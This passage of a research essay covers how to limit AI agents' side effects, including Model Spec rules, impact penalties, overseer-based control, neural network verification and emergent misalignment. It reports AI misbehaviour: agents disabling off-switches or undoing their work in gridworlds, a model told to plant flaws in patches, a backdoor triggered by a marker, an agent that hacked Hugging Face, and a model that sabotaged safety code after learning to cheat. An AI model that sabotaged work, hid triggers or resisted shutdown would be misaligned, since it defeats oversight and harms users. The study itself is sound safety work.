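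In the more detailed October 2025 version, OpenAI counted purchases, emails, deleted files and wider access permissions as side effects, and noted that even generating text uses the user's time and money. This list includes effects that the user may want, so it is closer to the programmer's sense of the term. Before an irreversible step, the model should make a backup, try a dry run or record how to reverse the damage. In one example, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. An agent that followed this advice on the server would have shown the administrator "old_results" before touching it.

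OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it has clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals, but that control of side effects is now a "user-level" principle, which a user can explicitly override. It had been at the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets what he calls a demotion, though he mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. The change may matter more for people other than the user, whom the old text also protected. On paper, the administrator could now waive a duty that protected her colleague's study, though the Model Spec's general value of minimising harm would presumably still apply.

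Another rule, set at root level, is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if it seems to be in a simulation or a test. This is sensible because a test can cause real harm if its isolation fails. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

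According to thezvi, the new version also forbids getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which would cover moving "old_results" into the cache folder. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user wants a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

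Anthropic relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, and suggests that the moment just before one is usually the best time to pause for human confirmation. Anthropic also reports that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, which is one reason it explains its rules. The wording of a rule therefore doesn't determine what a model learns from it, which fits D'Amour's findings. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

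OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction, writing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

All these duties are explicit in writing, but the text doesn't block anything when the agent issues a command. The limit at that moment comes from a disposition in the agent's weights, which training has pushed towards the text. Each duty is therefore a learned constraint with a written description, and both companies admit that the constraint and the description can differ. CNA reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

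The written description is still valuable because people can test models against it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's document. Such tests can support a statistical bound if, as is usually assumed, they resemble actual use. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes the stricter view that only actual use can show how well the models comply.

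Developers can also enforce some of these duties outside the model. In the 2025 version of the document, OpenAI recommended recording the agreed scope in a structured form, including the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that the platform could enforce it. One example is an agent that books a business trip with a budget of $4,000. If the only safeguard is the model's training, the budget is a learned constraint, and the agent might overspend. If the agent pays with a card that has a $4,000 limit, the bank will refuse any charge over the limit, whatever the model has learned. But OpenAI also told models in the same document to minimise the chance of "bad surprises", and no bank or operating system can check a payment or a deletion for that.

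## Measuring and penalising an agent's side effects

A designer who can't list every harmful side effect might try to forbid side effects in general. The simplest rule is a total ban, such as "affect nothing outside this volume of space". Suppose the volume is the server's metal case, and the agent deletes one old cache file. The fan blows slightly warmer air into the room, and the administrator sees on her screen that the disk has more free space. Both effects occur outside the case, so the rule forbids the deletion.

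The rule also forbids doing nothing. If the agent stays idle, the administrator sees that the disk is still full and orders a new one. Even a switched-off server exerts a gravitational pull on everything around it. Relaxing the rule to "affect no more than ten atoms an hour" doesn't help, because acting and doing nothing both affect far more than ten, so the rule still gives no reason to prefer either.

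A usable measure needs a baseline, which is a state of the world to compare with, and a measure of deviation, which gives the size of the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as separate choices. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. After each action, their agent receives

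r − β · d(s; b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the new state of the world, b is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets how much the deviation counts. If this worked, it would sidestep the frame problem, because nobody would have to list what should stay the same.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but this also penalises the agent for changes other people make. If a colleague deletes her own drafts during the clean-up, the server moves away from its starting state, and the agent can lower its penalty by stopping her. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. With most penalties based on the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

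The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The colleague's drafts would be gone in that world too, so the agent has no reason to save them. However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a server agent with this baseline might free 20 GB, collect its reward and then fill the space with useless files.

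Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at first, and by the time the vase falls, doing nothing would also leave it broken. The agent therefore has to forecast what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

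### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Any change that the agent cannot reverse gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. With S as the set of all states, relative reachability is

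d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in S. This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach any more.

Suppose a model of the server tracks only whether the cache and two studies are each present or gone, which gives 2³ = 8 states. The shop's software can recreate the cache, but nobody can recreate a study.

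| Action | States put out of reach | Relative reachability | Can the agent return to the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache | 0 of 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Delete one study | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | No |
| Delete both studies | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | No |

The measure separates the harmless deletion from the others, even though nobody has told the agent that studies matter. In a discounted version, R shrinks as the number of steps needed grows, so slow repairs also incur a penalty.

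The exact calculation must cover every pair of states, and a server with 1,000 files that may each be present or gone has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing a study counts no more than losing a random file that nobody can recreate. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure deviation by how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals changes. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the one its designers should have given it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though its designers never specified it.

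Their method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer picks auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent's reward becomes

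R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for its task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty a fraction of everything the agent could attain by staying idle.

Here are some invented values for the server:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the cache | Delete "old_results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the shop's website | 8 | 7 | 8 |
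| Store new video footage | 6 | 7 | 8 |

1. SCALE is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24.
2. Deleting the cache has a PENALTY of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, or 0.08 after scaling.
3. Deleting the study has a PENALTY of 10 + 0 + 2 = 12, or 0.5 after scaling.
4. Let the task reward be the share of the 50 GB that an action frees, which is 0.4 for the cache and 0.6 for the study.
5. With λ = 2, deleting the cache earns 0.4 − 0.17 = 0.23, and deleting the study earns 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent empties the cache and leaves the study alone.

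Any λ between 1.2 and 4.8 gives this result. With a lower λ, the agent deletes the study despite the penalty, and with a higher one it does nothing.

The extra room for video footage adds to the penalty even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues count gains deliberately, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps all its options, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also makes the agent more reluctant to make changes people would welcome.

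### Experiments in small worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are simulations on a small board of squares. Turner and colleagues used five. Each agent had at most 20 steps and earned 1 point for completing its task. The experimenters deducted 2 points for a particular side effect, but the agent never saw that deduction. For each trial they generated 30 auxiliary goals at random.

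| Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off-switch | Occurred | Occurred | Avoided |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Occurred | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

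AUP worked surprisingly well with random goals, and as few as five were enough in the crate world. The comparison with relative reachability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version of relative reachability tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. When Turner and colleagues gave AUP the inaction baseline, AUP put the vase back too, and when they made AUP count only losses, it disabled the off-switch. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses AUP's original baseline and also counts gains.

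The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it couldn't look far enough ahead to detect the shutdown it was preventing. That version also never finished its task when the weight λ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the simulation and left every auxiliary goal unattainable.

Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines and deviation measures in their own gridworlds, averaging each result over 20 runs. Relative reachability and AUP's measure both did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. But for each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Someone deploying a server agent would have no such score, and she could lose the study through one wrong choice of β.

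A gridworld usually contains one side effect that its designer put there. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a less predictable test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Disturbing one cell can therefore change a distant part of the board. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns that earn no points lie in between, and the test is whether the agent leaves them intact.

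To score an agent's side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run each level with and without the agent. They average the positions of the green cells over 1,000 further steps of each run, then calculate the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which is how much moving it would take to turn one into the other. They use averages because some levels contain cells that create new life at random, so no single future could serve as the baseline. There are 100 fixed test levels of each type, and a program generates new levels for training. Agents trained with a standard method completed their tasks but caused large side effects, and a simple penalty made them safe only in limited scenarios.

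*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is the best evidence that the idea works beyond toy examples, though SafeLife is still a simulation with a few simple rules. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, notes that it is hard to define a measure of side effects that suits many settings. Researchers have since adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate exact attainable values.

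### Where the measures go wrong

Most of the known problems are flaws in the measure itself, so better training would not remove them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines what an agent would do if it followed its reward perfectly.

Offsetting is hard to fix because people sometimes want it. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, it should close the door behind it, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to close the door, since the agent is penalised for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing it doesn't reduce that penalty. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to close the door, but also to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should reverse the steps it took towards its task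 but not the task's benefits, a distinction that none of the baselines they review can make.

One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose too much reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent would gain from resisting shutdown, because shutdown would end the reward.

Doing nothing is also not always safe. If an agent driving a car takes no action, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the stepwise baseline always contains a crash. The agent is therefore not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

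In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes many details. A person who walks across a field may alter the weather weeks later. If the penalty counts all such changes, a high weight stops the agent from acting, and a low weight may let real damage through. The problem would be worse for a more capable agent, because it could predict more of the changes. Describing the world in coarser terms helps somewhat, but weather is a coarse feature too. To distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane, the designer needs some notion of which changes are bad.

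AUP takes that notion from its auxiliary goals. In the server example, removing "recheck the study" from the list leaves a SCALE of 14, and both deletions then have a PENALTY of 2. With λ still at 2, deleting the study earns 0.31 and deleting the cache earns 0.11, so the agent now prefers to delete the study. Random goals worked in small worlds, where most of them depended on the same few objects. On a real server, a handful of random goals might all be unaffected by the loss of one folder.

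### Penalties can be outweighed

All these methods add a penalty to the agent's reward, and a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A constraint rules out the action whatever the reward. Krakovna and colleagues chose penalties because a constraint against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs for a large reward but deters it from breaking a vase to avoid a small delay.

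That flexibility relies on harmful actions never earning very much. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) works out when a fixed penalty fails. Suppose the agent can earn R by helping someone, or r by neglecting them and incurring a penalty c. It prefers neglect when r > R + c. With R = 3, a penalty of 10 fails once r exceeds 13, and a penalty of 1,000 fails once r exceeds 1,003. If the agent's values can grow without limit, no fixed penalty is enough.

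A penalty c can work if the values the agent assigns to actions always lie between −M and M. The best forbidden action is then worth at most M − c, and the worst permitted one is worth at least −M, so the agent always chooses a permitted action if c > 2M. When values have no such limit, Balogh uses a veto, which removes forbidden actions before the agent compares values. A high value can't override the veto, but how well the veto works depends on the list of forbidden actions. In Balogh's simulation, the only harms are giving someone poisoned water and failing to bring water in time, and both are fixed in advance.

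### Adjusting the penalty during use

Designers who use a penalty must also choose its weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that changes in response to results. It also replaces AUP's attainable values with scores from "overseers", which can be smaller language models, simple safety checks or anything else that produces a number.

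Each time the agent has to act, it proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One option is always a cautious default, a₀, such as doing nothing or asking the user. With qᵢ as the score from overseer i, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The system carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ and observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong. It then updates the weight:

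new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

α is the average loss that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen clean actions to offset the increase from one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over n actions:

1. Adding up the updates gives λₙ = λ₀ + η(total loss − αn), where λ₀ is the initial weight and λₙ is the weight after n actions.
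2. Rearranging this, the average loss equals α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn).
3. At some weight λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always takes the default. The default causes no loss, and λ stops rising. Since one update adds at most η, λ never exceeds λ̄ + η.
4. Therefore the average loss is at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the last term is 11/n. For a 5% target, the guarantee is then 16% after 100 actions and about 5.1% after 10,000. The operator usually won't know λ̄, so she can't tell in advance how many actions it will take for the guarantee to get close to the target.

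The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. This is a big advantage over the statistical bounds from testing, which require future cases to resemble past ones. But the proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the default is always available and never causes a loss, and that every other action changes at least one overseer's score. It also assumes that λ doesn't start too high and that the system sees each loss exactly and immediately. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay or random errors in the observed loss weaken the bound only temporarily. Errors that consistently favour the agent can weaken it permanently.

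The experimenters tested the method on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch served as the default. In about half the cases, the experimenters secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

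| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than the default. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% and then fell back. During the surge, the rate of flawed patches was 6.1% under the method with a 5% target, but rose to 18.2% under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

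Overman and Bayati also tried text adventures with ethical choices. In one game, a 10% target cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. A Claude model labelled the violations, and the default was whichever action had the fewest, so the system had a nearly ideal default.

In a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons, the method scored higher than AUP with a fixed weight (70 against 62), with about the same overall rate of violations. It waited less in winter, when there were fewer animals, and caused more harm than AUP in that season.

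That gridworld shows that the method treats α almost as a budget. A long run of actions without violations lowers λ and lets the agent take more risks. The bound also limits only the average. Deleting a temporary file by mistake and deleting the only copy of a study could each count as one violation, so an agent could stay within 5% and still destroy the study. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to rare catastrophes.

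They also concede that reliable information about losses often arrives late or comes from a fallible judge. In the software tests, the experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged. On the server, nobody had opened "old_results" for a year, so if the agent deleted it, the system would probably record a loss of zero and lower λ, making the next such deletion slightly more likely.

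## Proofs about learned components, and whether they survive further learning

Overman and Bayati's limit covers only the average loss, and their method doesn't use the internals of the model that proposes the actions. But once training stops, a neural network is a fixed calculation with known weights, so researchers can try to prove that the calculation has some property for every input in a stated range.

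### A proof for two neurons

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose the server agent scores folders with a tiny network and deletes a folder only if its score is above 1.5. The input x compares the folder's size with the average, and for ordinary folders it lies between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons, and its output y is their sum:

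h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The administrator wants to know that the agent will never delete an ordinary folder:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ y ≤ 1.5.

Testing a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them. Interval bounds avoid this by passing whole ranges through the network:

1. If x is between −1 and 1, so is −x.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1.
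3. Their sum y is therefore between 0 and 2.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The calculation allowed for both neurons reaching 1 together, which can't happen because h₁ is 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ is 1 only when x = −1. Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem:

4. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so h₂ = 0 and y is between 0 and 1.
5. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and y is again between 0 and 1.

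Every ordinary folder falls into one of these cases, so its score never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off can produce up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A practical verifier therefore has to handle most neurons without splitting on them.

### Collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks of a realistic size. Its algorithm, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. If the search rules out every such input, the property holds. The algorithm lets a neuron's output temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs the mismatch, splitting only on neurons that need repeated repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the ranges often settled the rest.

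They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, which replaced a 2 GB lookup table with less than 3 MB of data. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

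| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If it is distant and much slower, keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
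| If it is near and approaching from the left, advise "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 failures in the third row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when it was a turn. The specification, rather than the networks, needed correcting. Katz and colleagues note that their program used rounded arithmetic, so its results fall slightly short of strict proofs.

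### Verification in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it refines interval bounds and splits the problem where those bounds are too loose.

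An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, mostly weights. Many of the competition's networks have between one and seven million, and the largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone can prove every property proposed for it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as that image classifier. The competition includes some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but they work with images. One set of problems uses two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them small to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly.

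Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture alters the network's answer. One network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the answer was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that it would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. Another network classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and proved robust to changes of up to 8/255. Across six such networks, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 5% of 60,000 problems.

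Each of these proofs covers one picture and its near copies, so the next picture needs its own proof. The 66% is only a statistical estimate of how often that proof will succeed. It is also unclear what would count as a near copy of an instruction to the server agent. A photograph of a dog is still recognisable after every pixel changes slightly, but changing "delete the old results" to "delete the odd results" may change what the user is asking for.

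The verifiers make mistakes too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although an AI wrote most of its code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make verifiers supply proofs that other programs can check.

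### From outputs to effects

All of these proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Even if a proof guarantees that the network will advise "strong right" when another aircraft approaches from the left, the two aircraft can still collide if a sensor misjudges the distance, the advised aircraft turns too slowly, or the other aircraft turns the same way. In the folder example, the proof protects a folder only if the harness measures x correctly and applies the threshold of 1.5.

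A few of the competition's problems go further by combining a network with a model of whatever it controls. In one set of nine control tasks, a verifier has to show that a system inside a safe region stays there. If π(s) is the network's action in state s, f gives the next state and S is the safe region, the property is

s ∈ S ⇒ f(s, π(s)) ∈ S.

If this is true of every state in S, a system that starts in S never leaves it. The proof then covers an effect in the world, provided the real system behaves as f predicts. In these tasks, two to six numbers describe the whole state.

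### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI in general. Under the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

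They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with early bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model can also be a set W of possible models, to allow for facts that nobody knows. A guarantee with a limit of ε then has the form

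P_w(violation) ≤ ε for every w in W.

For example, the administrator of the online shop whose product pictures are in the server's cache could add two facts to the model to rule out a slowdown while the site recreates deleted pictures. Recreating a picture takes at most 0.3 seconds of processing, and the site can spare 600 seconds of processing an hour. If the agent deletes at most 2,000 pictures an hour, recreating them takes at most 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 seconds, so the site doesn't slow down.

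The proof would also hold if recreating a picture actually took 0.17 seconds, because the model requires only an upper limit. But if the shop started producing every picture in three sizes without telling the administrator, recreating one could take 0.9 seconds. The same deletions could then require 1,800 seconds of processing, which would slow down the site even though the proof contained no mistake.

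In a widely discussed critique, Andrew Dickson argues that such gaps will defeat the proposal. He expects the proofs to cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and to hold for short periods at best. They would also need detailed data about the world's current state, which is often unavailable. He notes that engineers verified landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

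Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the biological models needed for some of the proposed guarantees would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which could be true even if the exact starting temperature is unknown. If the model allows for everything that might happen, a proof based on it also applies to the real system. She adds that a runtime monitor can switch to a safer backup when events depart from the model, and that even a short-term guarantee is useful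 if the system has to stop or pass a new check when the guarantee expires.

This reply answers the objection that a world model has to be perfect, but it leaves a difficult trade-off. If a model allows for too much, proofs about it are too weak to be useful, like the range from 0 to 2 in the neuron example. If the administrator assumed that recreating a picture could take up to an hour, the agent could hardly delete anything. A tighter model is more useful but more likely to leave out something real, and no proof about the model can show that it leaves nothing out.

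Ammann also expects AI to make modelling and proofs much less work. Kan and colleagues' later results with Iris support her on proofs, but there is less evidence for modelling. Ye and colleagues missed errors in specifications they had reviewed by hand, even though those specifications described only software. The proposal looks most promising for systems that engineers can already model well, such as a power supply or a single machine. It is much further from working for an agent with a general command line and internet access.

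### When the weights change

A proof about a network covers one set of weights. In the folder example, both neurons had a weight of 1 in the final sum. Suppose someone complains that the agent should have deleted a huge folder, and learning from this complaint raises the weight on h₁ to 1.6. An ordinary folder with x = 1 now scores 1.6, so the agent deletes it.

The administrator could prove the property for a range of weights instead. If the final weights are w₁ and w₂, then y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. At most one of the neurons is above zero at a time, so an ordinary folder's score can't exceed the larger weight. If a separate program rejects any update that changes another weight or raises w₁ or w₂ above 1.5, the property will still hold after any amount of learning.

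This is harder in a large network because allowing millions of weights to vary widens the intervals at every layer. The final range is usually too wide to prove anything unless the permitted changes are tiny. Developers mostly retrain models without limiting the changes, then test the new version.

### Narrow training, broad changes

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that updating a model on one subject can change its behavior on very different ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

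The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged the answers. On eight questions chosen in advance, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

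Two control experiments help to explain the result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough, and the effect seems to have depended also on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular marker. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present, and almost never without it. Someone who didn't know about the marker could have tested the model for a long time and seen nothing wrong.

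*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models fine-tuned on different data, namely bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

These experimenters chose harmful training data, so their rates don't show how often an ordinary update goes wrong. A study by Anthropic in November 2025 came closer to normal training. After a model learned to cheat on programming tasks like those Anthropic uses in training, it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The researchers had given it information about ways to cheat, but they hadn't trained it to sabotage anything.

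The damage may be easy to repair once somebody finds it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. Finding the damage can also be easy if the tests cover the affected behaviour. When 6% of answers are misaligned, the chance that 50 independent answers include none is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. But a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code might test only its code and miss the damage elsewhere.

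### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

An agent that modifies itself makes this problem worse, because people may not see each change before it takes effect. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox call for AI systems that provably keep human-friendly values even as they repeatedly improve themselves.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a machine in 2003 that demands a proof before each change. His Gödel machine is a theoretical design that starts with some program for its task, a measure of success called utility, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. It works as follows:

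1. One part of the program carries out the task.
2. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for a proposed rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search.
3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. It may rewrite any of its own code, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the second step includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so if the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should have put off.

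The guarantee covers only the utility the designer wrote down. If the server's utility were the amount of free space, the machine might prove that a rewrite that deletes "old_results" is an improvement. The axioms also have to describe the machine's surroundings, which raises the same difficulty as the world model in Guaranteed Safe AI. As Schmidhuber acknowledged, some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, so the machine will never make them.

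### The Löbian obstacle

A further problem arises if the new version will also act on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms and rules T, that the action is safe. Suppose also that it can build a successor that does the same but searches for proofs faster. The agent can't check the successor's proofs one by one, because they don't exist yet, so it needs a general reason to believe that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

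Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gets in the way. It applies to any system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. With □X standing for "T proves X", the theorem is

if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X.

The consequences for the agent follow in three steps:

1. To trust its successor, the agent has to prove □X → X in T for every statement X of the form "this action is safe".
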